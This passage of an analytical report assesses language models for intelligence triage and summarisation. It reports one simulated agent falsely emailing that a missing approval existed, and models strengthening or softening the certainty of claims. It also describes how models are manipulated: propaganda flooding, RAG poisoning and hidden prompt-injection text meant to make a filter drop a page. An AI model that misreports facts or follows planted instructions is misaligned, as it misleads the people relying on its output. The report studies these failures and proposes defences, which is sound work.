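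Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed the data and rejected the comparison. Redgrave had credited the machine-learning tool only with documents that the contract lawyers also called relevant, but had credited aiR with everything it selected. When the same rule applied to both tools, aiR no longer led:

| Tool | Recall with no human check | Recall after the contract lawyers' check |
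|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |
| Machine-learning tool | 97.2% | 64% |

The 97.2 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the tool selected about three-quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the two products are comparable. They also favor some older methods, one of which matched aiR after training on only 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions. They designed those methods, so an independent check of that part of the analysis would be useful.

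Both tools lost about 30 points of recall when lawyers checked their selections, because the lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert called relevant. The expert rejected 61 percent of what the lawyers accepted. Such disagreement is normal. In earlier studies, two professional reviewers agreed on only 16 to 35 percent of the documents that either marked relevant. Even when one expert judged the same documents twice, the two sets of choices overlapped by only 60 to 81 percent. Recall therefore depends on who judges relevance, and two analysts would probably not pick the same 50 items out of 100,000.

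False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using these tools for intelligence. The published figures imply that aiR selected about 224 of the expert's 1,000 documents, 160 of them wrongly, for a false alarm rate of about 17 percent. At that rate, it would pass about 17,000 irrelevant items on the 100,000-item day while catching 44 of the 50 that matter. Machine-assisted review achieved a much lower rate in a 2009 test on 569,034 emails, of which 0.3 to 1.5 percent were relevant, depending on the topic. It wrongly selected fewer than 1 percent of the irrelevant emails, but recall was 86.5 percent on the topic with the lowest precision (the share of selected items that are relevant) and 69.2 percent on the one with the highest. The filter in the example, with 95 percent recall and 1 percent false alarms, is therefore good by the standards of legal review, and its task is harder because only 0.05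 percent of its items matter.

Cormack and Grossman caution that the results may not carry over to cases that few people have written about, because the opioid lawsuits received heavy press coverage. A language model may have done well partly because its training data included explanations of the case. This caution applies directly to warnings of unprecedented events.

### Screening studies for research reviews

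Medical researchers face a similar task when they write a systematic review, which is meant to gather every study on a question. They screen thousands of titles and abstracts and keep only a small share. Because people traditionally read every title and abstract, researchers can compare a model's rejections with human decisions.

Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* that results for language models have been inconsistent. They suspected that written instructions alone gave a model too little context, so they trained a small model on one review in which people had rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts. Its weighted F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, rose by about 81 percent over the untrained version. But a weighted score gives most weight to the larger group, which in screening is normally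 the rejected studies. The gain could come mostly from recognizing irrelevant studies, so it is weak evidence that the model misses fewer relevant ones.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) uses better measures. It weighs recall against the amount of reading a model saves and checks whether repeated runs agree. Consistency matters for intelligence too, because if one run passes a report and another rejects it, whether the analyst sees it depends on luck.

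### Full-length cyber threat reports

Even when a report passes triage, a model can miss details when extracting information from it. The closest public test to intelligence work used reports on hacking campaigns, written by security companies and bloggers. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave 350 of them to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2. Earlier studies had found precision of 83 to 89 percent, but on sentences or short paragraphs. The 350 reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had more than 21,000.

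The models had to name the hacking group, the campaign (the group plus its starting date), the software vulnerabilities that the group exploited and its method of entry. These are the results when the models received instructions but no worked examples:

| Detail | Recall, three models | Precision, three models | Average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% | 16 points |
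| Campaign | 72–77% | 72–77% | 25 points |
| Vulnerabilities | 87–90% | 67–72% | 28 points |
| Method of entry | 74–83% | 53–68% | 13 points |

The models missed at least a tenth of the vulnerabilities and about a quarter of the campaigns. Real reports often mention other groups that used the same technique or other attacks by the same group, and Mezzi and colleagues say the models missed items because they confused this background with the report's main subject.

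The last column measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 70 percent confidence to a hundred answers, about 70 of them are right. The researchers calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers, but could not do the same for the other two models. Software often uses confidence to decide what to keep, so a badly overconfident model can lead it to keep false details, and a badly underconfident one can lead it to discard true details before an analyst sees them.

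Extra training on similar reports sometimes made the models perform worse. GPT-4o's recall for campaigns fell from 72 to 58 percent, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 25 to 48 points. But Gemini's recall for methods of entry rose from 74 to 84 percent. Across ten repeats of each extraction, the models' average scores barely changed, though a model could still have found different details each time.

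All three models date from 2024 and have been replaced by far more capable ones, so current systems probably have lower error rates. The two weaknesses the study identified, distraction by background material and unreliable confidence, are still worth testing for in any model an agency adopts.

### Three ways to plant material

Mezzi and colleagues left deliberate deception out of their study because "there are already big security problems without calling attackers into play". Intelligence agencies must account for it because foreign governments know that agencies monitor their press and websites, and can publish planted material, content written so that a machine will select, repeat or misread it. A government can flood sources with the same story, write text that ranks highly for the questions analysts are likely to ask, or hide instructions in a page for the model that processes it.

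Flooding has caused the most public argument because of the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites with no connection to the newspaper of that name. The sites mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a group that campaigns against disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass publication meant to influence language models. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the group says it found the sites so awkward for people to use that it concluded they were mainly meant for machines.

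### Does the Pravda network shape chatbot answers?

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that a Moscow-based network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33 percent of the time. According to The Decoder, they tested the chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread.

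*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, reached a very different figure. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern in April 2025, repeating each question four times per city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 percent) cited Pravda sites, but only four of those used the citation to support a false claim. Nearly all the citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers attribute this to "data voids", topics that reliable outlets barely cover, so that a search finds mainly poor sources.

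They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as false. The practices they criticize could explain much of the gap between 33 and 5 percent, but their own study was small, covered a single day and cannot rule out other explanations. The two theories are also compatible, as the researchers partly concede when they note that someone can create a data void on purpose. A propagandist who fills an existing gap in coverage has still influenced the answer.

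The disagreement therefore matters less for intelligence work than for ordinary users. The study is reassuring for the public because few people ask highly specific questions on neglected topics, but intelligence analysts ask them as part of their job.

For such questions the results are worse. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims promoted by Kremlin-aligned sites and ignored by mainstream outlets. Both models repeated the claim in about 70 percent of 128 answers. When they did, Mistral presented it as true 48 percent of the time and Claude 28 percent. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken a Ukrainian village called Volnoye, Mistral gave answers ranging from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude cited the Russian defense ministry and added that it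 had found no independent confirmation, the kind of caveat that analysts are supposed to give under Directive 203.

The language of a question may matter more than its topic. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's strategic communications center in Riga, analyzed 18,263 answers that AI assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6 percent of their answers in Russian, 9.8 percent in English and 4 percent in Latvian. Only 1 percent of those citations were to the Pravda network. Most were to official Russian institutions and openly state-run media.

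In September, before the study came out, the center's director said deliberate poisoning of the models was the most likely explanation, partly because a similar test in another country had found nothing comparable, according to the Latvian news site bb.lv (2026). The finished study found evidence against this. Exposure did not rise before the election, and answers in Russian about Sweden's election showed the same pattern, at 20.9 percent. The hostile sources also appeared most often on well-documented topics, which does not fit the data-void theory well. The researchers mainly attribute the exposure to how the assistants choose sources.

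The researchers found the answers generally factual, but the assistants rarely told the reader who was behind a source. Of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state outlets, 42 named the outlet in the main text, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. An analyst who researches a country in its own language could receive a summary based on its government's claims and learn this only by checking the citations.

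The evidence against a large effect from the Pravda network itself is now fairly strong. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found Russian state-linked sources in 18 percent of 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine, but only two links to Pravda sites. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR got Pravda citations for two of 30 questions, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. Because these studies count citations, they could miss claims that started on a Pravda site but reached an answer through another page or the model's training data.

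Developers can keep the material out of that data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose makers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and then filtered Russian-language material by topic. Users can also block sites when a model searches the web. In GDI's test, blocking 191 sites cut the number of answers drawing on them from 30 of 34 to one. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. The claims may also have been on unlisted sites.

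Intelligence agencies also have a reason to avoid blocking, because they need to know what a hostile government is telling its public. An analyst would want to see the Volnoye story, labeled with its origin.

### Why counting reports fails

Before the Iraq war, repeated reports from one informant, Curveball, made his fabricated claims look well supported. A government can create the same effect at almost no cost with a network of websites, since each page looks like another source.

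People are vulnerable to repetition even when they know nothing about the sources. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 1977 experiment in which students rated 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students judged repeated statements, true or false, more likely to be valid than the others.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested language models on the same weakness. They made up false claims about invented people and asked four models whether each claim was true, after showing them reports from invented news outlets. Without a report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

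| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Three copies of a report greatly increased acceptance by the two smaller models, Llama and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that consistently acted on the note about the shared source, but it still accepted every claim when the reports used different words, so rewording a story would serve a propagandist better than reprinting it.

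The apparent source of the reports also mattered. When the three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes Pravda as a network of about 150 "seemingly independent" sites, which offers the variety of apparent sources that a single outlet lacks. Llama and phi4 accepted claims less often with ten copies than with three.

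An earlier experiment, *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), found that giving a model extra copies of a document had little effect on how often it answered correctly. This is compatible with the results above. Copies add no new information, so they cannot make answers much more accurate, but they can make a model more confident in the claims in the original.

Copying is also common in honest journalism. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues matched 18.9 percent to a near-copy in another outlet, mostly because papers ran the same agency story or shared an owner. They call this a lower bound. An analyst or program that counts each article as an independent source will therefore overestimate the number of sources, even when nobody is trying to deceive.

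The researchers' defence is to group the copies and show the model only one report from each group. They tested it on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims:

- phi4 had accepted 57 to 67 percent of the lies. With grouping, it accepted 9 percent when the lies spread as copies, 14 percent when other models had reworded them, and 34 percent when the rewording added invented details.
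- Llama had accepted 56 to 62 percent. Its figures with grouping were 7, 9 and 25 percent.

The defence also made the models accept fewer true claims, by 2.4 points in one case and 10 in the other. Standard software for finding duplicates compares wording and caught none of the reworded stories, so the researchers instead checked whether a later report named any people or places missing from the earlier one. This worked on stories that models had reworded, but it recognized only 17 percent of ordinary articles that journalists had based on someone else's report.

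The study offers no defense against outlets that agree on a lie and write it up separately, which the researchers call an open problem. Intelligence agencies have long faced human versions of this problem, such as two agents who repeat a story that a foreign service gave them. Knowing how each source learned something helps more than comparing the texts.

### Writing text to rank highly

A single well-placed page can reach a reader without the volume that flooding relies on. Retrieval favors passages that resemble the question, so a page that answers a likely question in nearly the same words has an advantage. A page that looks like it comes from an encyclopedia or a research institute may gain more, because language models tend to favor institutional sources. However, Metales and colleagues cite research in which repetition reversed that tendency.

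The think tank Demos calls this "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model documents found by a search. It examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, 31 percent used them without naming their source, and 52 percent refuted them, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

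Other campaigns are known only from plans. In *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Lautman summarizes leaked documents that Bloomberg obtained about a Russian contractor's "Project 2026". The project would include copies of Wikipedia, fake think tanks and reference sites built for AI developers to collect. The documents show what the contractor hoped to sell to its sponsors, so they are weak evidence that any of it worked.

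The wording of the question matters too. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, neutral questions led to Russian state-linked sources 11 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view and 24 percent for those that demanded evidence for one. In the Riga study, 80 percent of answers about discrimination against Russian speakers in Latvia cited hostile-state sources, as did 56.7 percent of answers about minority-language rights. Analysts can reduce the risk by asking the same question in several ways, including one that assumes the opposite answer.

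### Hiding instructions in a page

A language model receives its instructions and documents as a single text, so it may treat something in a document as an instruction. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection. An attacker can hide them from human readers, for example by making the letters the same color as the background. In triage, the planted text might tell the model to rate the page as unimportant or to leave a subject out of its summary.

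There is little public evidence on this threat to intelligence triage. Mezzi and colleagues mention prompt injection but set it aside, and no published test appears to measure how often a hidden instruction makes an intelligence filter drop a report. Success rates from other products would be a rough guide at best, because they depend on the model, the wording of the instruction and the surrounding software.

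Two straightforward defences are to have software strip out any text that a human reader would not see, or compare a model's score for the full page with its score for the visible part. A difference between the scores would be worth reporting, since it would suggest that someone tried to influence the model. Another common defence is to prevent a model that handles outside documents from sending messages or changing files. That limits theft and sabotage but does little to protect triage, because an attacker only needs the model to give a document a low score.

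### Burying a true report

If an adversary plants a lie, analysts may check it, recognize it as false, and learn what the adversary wants them to believe. Burying a true report is safer, because none of the material used to bury it has to be false.

In the example above, the analysts can read about 1,050 items a day. Suppose the neighbor releases 20,000 more: road closures, interviews with soldiers, and local news about exercises, all accurate and full of military detail. If the filter passes a tenth of them, the analysts face more than 3,000 items. They can skim, or raise the cutoff until the number is manageable. A true warning that had scored just above the old cutoff would then fall below the new one, even though the filter still gave it the same score.

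A Russian campaign called Operation Overload used a similar tactic on human analysts, flooding them with requests to debunk false stories, according to the study of data voids. No public test shows how many genuine warnings such a flood can displace from an intelligence queue. Grouping copies would help when many sites repeat one story, but less against 20,000 separate, accurate items.

Flooding is easiest in open sources, where anyone can publish. To flood the channel that carries agents' reports, a government would need double agents or staged communications. An agency can therefore protect secret reports by ranking them separately, so that no number of web pages can push one out of the queue. This protection is lost when someone searches everything at once. If an official asks one system for all recent reporting on the border, an agent's warning again competes with reports of road closures.

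## Experiments on whether machine rewriting keeps the stated degree of certainty

After a report passes triage, a language model may reword or shorten it, and the new version can sound more or less certain than the original. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this certainty distortion when the rewriting was supposed to keep the meaning. Researchers have tested for it using scientific papers, X-ray reports and simulated office messages, but apparently not intelligence assessments. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI for open-source work, found no study in which a system fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which includes giving sound confidence levels and showing where sources disagree.

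### Stated certainty, model confidence and truth

When a model summarizes the agencies' border judgment, "likely an exercise, low confidence", its own estimate may be more or less certain than theirs. A faithful summary keeps the agencies' stated degree of certainty, regardless of the model's estimate or what the troops turn out to be doing.

When an official asks a chatbot a question, the hedges in the reply are the model's own, so the model's confidence matters more. Researchers can estimate that confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers contradict each other. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, did this for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They calculated the average confidence behind phrases such as "I think" on one batch of questions. That average was off by 8 to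 16 points on similar questions and 12 to 29 points on questions of another kind.

Most of the models seemed to rank the phrases in a consistent order, but part of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings for Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn much less from a model's choice of hedge than from whether it hedges at all.

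*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which ChatGPT answered 67 percent of questions about news articles incorrectly but hedged only 7.5 percent of its answers.

### How often rewording changes the certainty

Belem and colleagues asked models to paraphrase sentences and compared each paraphrase with the original. In one example, an X-ray report lists a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, but a model's paraphrase states that the disease is the cause.

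Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each pair of sentences without being told which was the original, and rated on a five-point scale which one expressed the main finding with more certainty. The researchers ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted a tie when the two ratings favored different sentences. Their distortion rate is the share of pairs in which certainty went up or down.

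To check the judge, the researchers had 129 people rate 240 of the pairs. The raters often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The automated judge matched the group's average rating better than a typical person did, with a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. The rates below therefore describe how a text sounds to readers on average, and two officials could easily disagree about a particular sentence.

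The main experiment used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from X-ray reports. Each model paraphrased both kinds of text, rewrote the scientific findings as newspaper copy, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which certainty changed:

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
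| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. Llama, however, weakened X-ray findings more often than it strengthened them, and both Llama and GPT-5.4 nano strengthened and weakened scientific claims about equally often.

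The models were most likely to change the certainty of the most tentative claims. Four of the five strengthened 50 to 75 percent of the least certain scientific sentences, while the models weakened 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones. Tentative sentences have more room to become firmer, but the two groups were the same size, so that room alone cannot explain the difference.

The cause is still unclear. In the news task, some models wrote phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", which leave no room for a hedge. Shorter outputs did not fully account for the effect, and the models' own beliefs about the claims did not predict it. Belem and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings could contribute because it may reward decisive answers, but they did not test this.

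Single sentences differ greatly from a daily brief, so the researchers also had the models summarize 500 academic abstracts. Certainty changed in 15 to 25 percent of the claims, a lower rate than for single sentences, but the models strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. At a rate of 20 percent, a brief with ten judgments would contain about two altered ones. The method compares only claims that appear in both texts, so it does not count judgments that the summary omits. It has not been checked against human readers as thoroughly as the sentence test has.

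The judge also gave a single verdict on certainty, so it might report little or no change if a summary kept "likely" but dropped the sentence about low confidence. A test for an intelligence agency would have to score likelihood and analytic confidence separately.

### Conclusions that grow broader

A summary can also keep the source's hedges but apply its claim too widely. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts. One abstract reported that a diabetes drug, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients and left out the doses and the 26 weeks.

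The researchers looked for three signs of a broader claim: a statement about a whole category that gives no quantity, a change from past to present tense, and a finding turned into a recommendation. All three could occur in the border case. For example, "Images from two of the five camps showed firing ranges on Tuesday" might become "the troops are conducting live-fire training", which suggests that all five camps are involved and that the training is still going on when someone reads the summary on Friday.

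Two specialists coded the texts, and a third person who did not know where each text came from checked 100 of them. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, far higher than those of Belem's raters, probably because tense and quantity are easier to spot than tone. The table gives the number of medical texts out of 100 that contained a broad conclusion. The last column gives the results when the prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

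| Text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |

Asking the models for accuracy roughly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion, though the odds fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Summaries by GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts in how often they contained broad conclusions. This is limited reassurance, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts contained, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

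Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries. If 20 percent of the expert summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 55 percent of the machine summaries would. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

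### Stronger models and the opposite error

Larger models did not reliably preserve certainty. Belem and colleagues repeated two of their tasks with bigger versions of three of the models. Subtracting the share of strengthened claims from the total share of changed ones gives these results for science rewritten as news:

| Model | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23% | 21% |
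| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as the smaller model in its family, but it mostly weakened claims. It strengthened the claims in 16 percent of X-ray sentences and weakened them in 3 percent, so the direction of change depended on the task as well as the model.

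Newer GPT models rewrite more cautiously. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, softened 38 percent of the claims and retracted 7.9 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12 percent and retracted 0.4 percent. Astra retracted at least one claim in about 40 percent of the paragraphs that analyzed results, sometimes by writing that the comparisons did not establish what the authors had concluded.

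The models' behavior depended heavily on the request. When the researchers asked only for polishing, none of the models added more unsupported qualifications than the authors' own text contained. This is encouraging for intelligence summaries, where nobody asks the model to anticipate a reviewer. But the study's main measures count claims that a model softened or retracted, so polishing could still have made some claims firmer.

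Two doctoral students compared Astra's revisions with the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected overstated claims. Most of the added qualifications they checked were of no use to a careful reader. In the border case, a similar revision might read "The reporting does not establish that the troops are exercising". That is true and might be sound advice, but a leader who read it would not know that the agencies had judged an exercise likely.

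### Several rewrites in a row

Several people handle a piece of intelligence in turn, and models may soon do the work at more than one stage. To simulate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Most of the change in scientific findings came with the first rewrite, but changes in X-ray findings kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened the stated certainty of 20 percent of the X-ray findings after one rewrite and 40 percent after five.

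The first rewrite strengthened 20 percent of the findings, and the total reached 40 percent after the fifth. If each rewrite had strengthened a random 20 percent of the findings still intact, the total would have been 67 percent, so the shifts were not independent. The last four rewrites each strengthened only about 7 percent of the remaining findings on average.

One likely reason is that some wordings are easy to strengthen and change in the early rewrites, while others are harder to change. Later rewrites may also have restored some doubt. An agency that checked only the first rewrite would miss about half of the eventual distortion. Comparing only the final text with the original would reveal all of it, but not which rewrites caused it.

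The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many words expressing doubt as the scientific ones, 4.84 per hundred against 1.54, so later rewrites had more of them to remove. Intelligence assessments also contain many such words, and they describe particular events that are not in a model's training data. If those features explain the pattern, one careful paraphrase of an assessment would do modest harm and a series of paraphrases would do more.

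Passing work between AI agents can remove much more of the stated uncertainty than paraphrasing does. *EAIR* (2026) simulated office tasks with ten models, in which a manager's tentative statement passed from agent to agent. The first handoff removed the manager's hedge in 137 of 146 summaries, or 94 percent. In one run, an agent noticed that an approval was missing and later sent an email falsely stating that it existed. In 60 of the 96 runs that showed some drift of this kind, the drift was caught before it reached the customer.

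Handoffs can weaken a firm judgment too. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives an example in which the record still mentioned a missing approval but no longer presented resolving it before sending as a requirement. An intelligence summary could weaken a warning in the same way. "Seek confirmation of the source's account before reducing the alert" might become "some questions about the source remain", which omits the instruction to seek confirmation first.

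### Words tied to probabilities

Even when a word is unchanged, a model can assign it a different probability than people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5, to assign a probability to each of 11 expressions, ten times per model. They compared the answers with a benchmark built from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in the right order and agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the other words somewhat higher probabilities than people do.

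"Possible" was the most problematic word. On average, models read it as about 51 percent and people as about 37 percent. People also disagree widely among themselves, and Ulmer and colleagues report uses and readings of the word from 17 to 89 percent. If a summary shortens the British term "realistic possibility" (40 to just under 50 percent) to "possible", the average person's reading is below the official range and the average model's is above it.

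Petridis and colleagues also gave the models a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word meant. Most models gave a number close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. When summarizing a report, one of those models could replace a percentage with a word that a second model would turn into a quite different percentage.

According to Petridis and colleagues, earlier work by Belem found that models assign a higher probability to the same phrase when they consider the statement true, and that this effect is substantially larger than in people. A model that considers an exercise more plausible than an attack might therefore assign a higher probability to "likely an exercise" than to "likely an attack", even if the analysts meant the same range by both. The models in the 2026 experiment were given the words without a statement and without the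 official American or British ranges. Printing the range beside the word, as in "likely (55–80 percent)", would give human and machine readers the same reference.

### How human writers compare

People also strengthen claims when they rewrite them. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30 percent of scientific findings were exaggerated in media coverage. Using their own judge, they found that certainty changed, in either direction, in 23.9 percent of the human-written news versions and 44 to 75 percent of the models' versions of the same findings. The comparison is rough because the journalists had more context and were writing for their own purposes.

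The *Journal Watch* summaries, written by experts for other experts, were not significantly broader than the articles they covered. Peters and Chin-Yee expect more exaggeration from press offices and marketing departments, which gain from attention. They also cite an earlier clinical study in which readers preferred summaries by specially adapted models to human ones for completeness and correctness. A trained intelligence editor probably resembles a medical expert more than a reporter. But the people who wrote the public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate had access to the classified text and still cut "we judge" from its main findings.

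The evidence that machines do worse than people is therefore strongest for older models compared with careful specialists. No study appears to have put human writers and current models through the same chain of rewrites, so there is no human figure to compare with the 40 percent for Claude Haiku.

### Instructions and settings

The easiest remedy is a better instruction. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty of the original. With all three instructions, the share of distorted paraphrases fell from 51 to 40 percent and that of distorted news versions from 64 to 42 percent. Only the instruction about certainty balanced the increases and decreases in certainty. That balance would remove the overall tilt toward confidence across a year of briefs, but even with all three instructions, about four in ten rewrites still changed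 the certainty.

A request for accuracy is riskier because it can mean staying close to the source or staying close to the facts. When Liao and colleagues asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, without mentioning reviewers, Astra retracted claims as often as it had for peer review. Peters and Chin-Yee's instruction to be accurate made conclusions broader. An agency would do better to specify what must stay the same, such as the likelihood term and the confidence level, than to ask for an accurate summary.

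Findings conflict on whether summarization software should run at a low temperature. Temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable next word, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at zero than at 0.7, and they recommend a low setting for important work. Belem and colleagues found that zero made certainty distortion more common in every model they tested, mostly by strengthening claims. Both could be right, because the first study measured scope, the second measured certainty, and they used different models. An agency could not assume that a setting that narrows conclusions also preserves hedges.

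### Locking the likelihood phrase

A firmer remedy is to keep the model from writing the likelihood phrase. A partial precedent is GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence that prescribes wording for each level of certainty. According to *Effectiveness of Physical Exercise Programs in Reducing Secondary Lymphedema*, a treatment "has an effect" if certainty is high, "probably has" one if it is moderate and "may have" one if it is low. Changing "may have" to "has" therefore overstates the certainty by two levels. *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness* describes similar set phrases in summaries for the public, where "It is unclear if" means very low certainty. Writers have to choose these phrases correctly, but an intelligence agency could have software insert them.

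For the border judgment, analysts would enter the claim, the likelihood term, the confidence level and the reason for it in separate fields. The model would draft the summary with a placeholder where the likelihood belongs. Software would then insert "likely (55–80 percent)" and "low confidence" from the analysts' record and reject any draft missing a placeholder. The check needs no judge because it only compares the phrase with the record. Writing each summary from that record instead of from the previous summary would also stop errors from accumulating.

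None of these experiments appears to have tested such a system, and a model could distort a judgment without changing the locked field. It might write "The exercise, which is likely to end on Friday, involves 20,000 troops", which applies "likely" to a different claim and presents the exercise as fact. It could also join two locked judgments. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the troops are exercising and, if they are, a 60 percent chance that they will leave by Friday. Each judgment is "likely" by itself, but the chance that both are true is 36 percent, which American analysts would call "unlikely". The software would therefore have to lock the whole sentence containing each judgment and let the model write only the surrounding text, though a headline could still overstate the locked sentence.

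Belem and colleagues suggest another approach, in which a second program compares each rewrite with its source and rejects any that change the degree of certainty. This could catch a headline that presents an uncertain claim as fact, which an exact match would miss. But the program would face the same problem as people, who agree only weakly on which of two sentences sounds surer. An agency could use the lock for key judgments and the comparison for everything else.

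Locking also preserves the analysts' mistakes. If they wrote "likely" when the evidence supports only "roughly even chance", the leader would receive the same error. Astra's retractions suggest that a strong model could spot some of these cases. Its objection would be most useful in a note to the analysts before they publish, when someone can accept or reject it. If the model softens the summary instead, the leader cannot tell the agencies' judgment from the model's.

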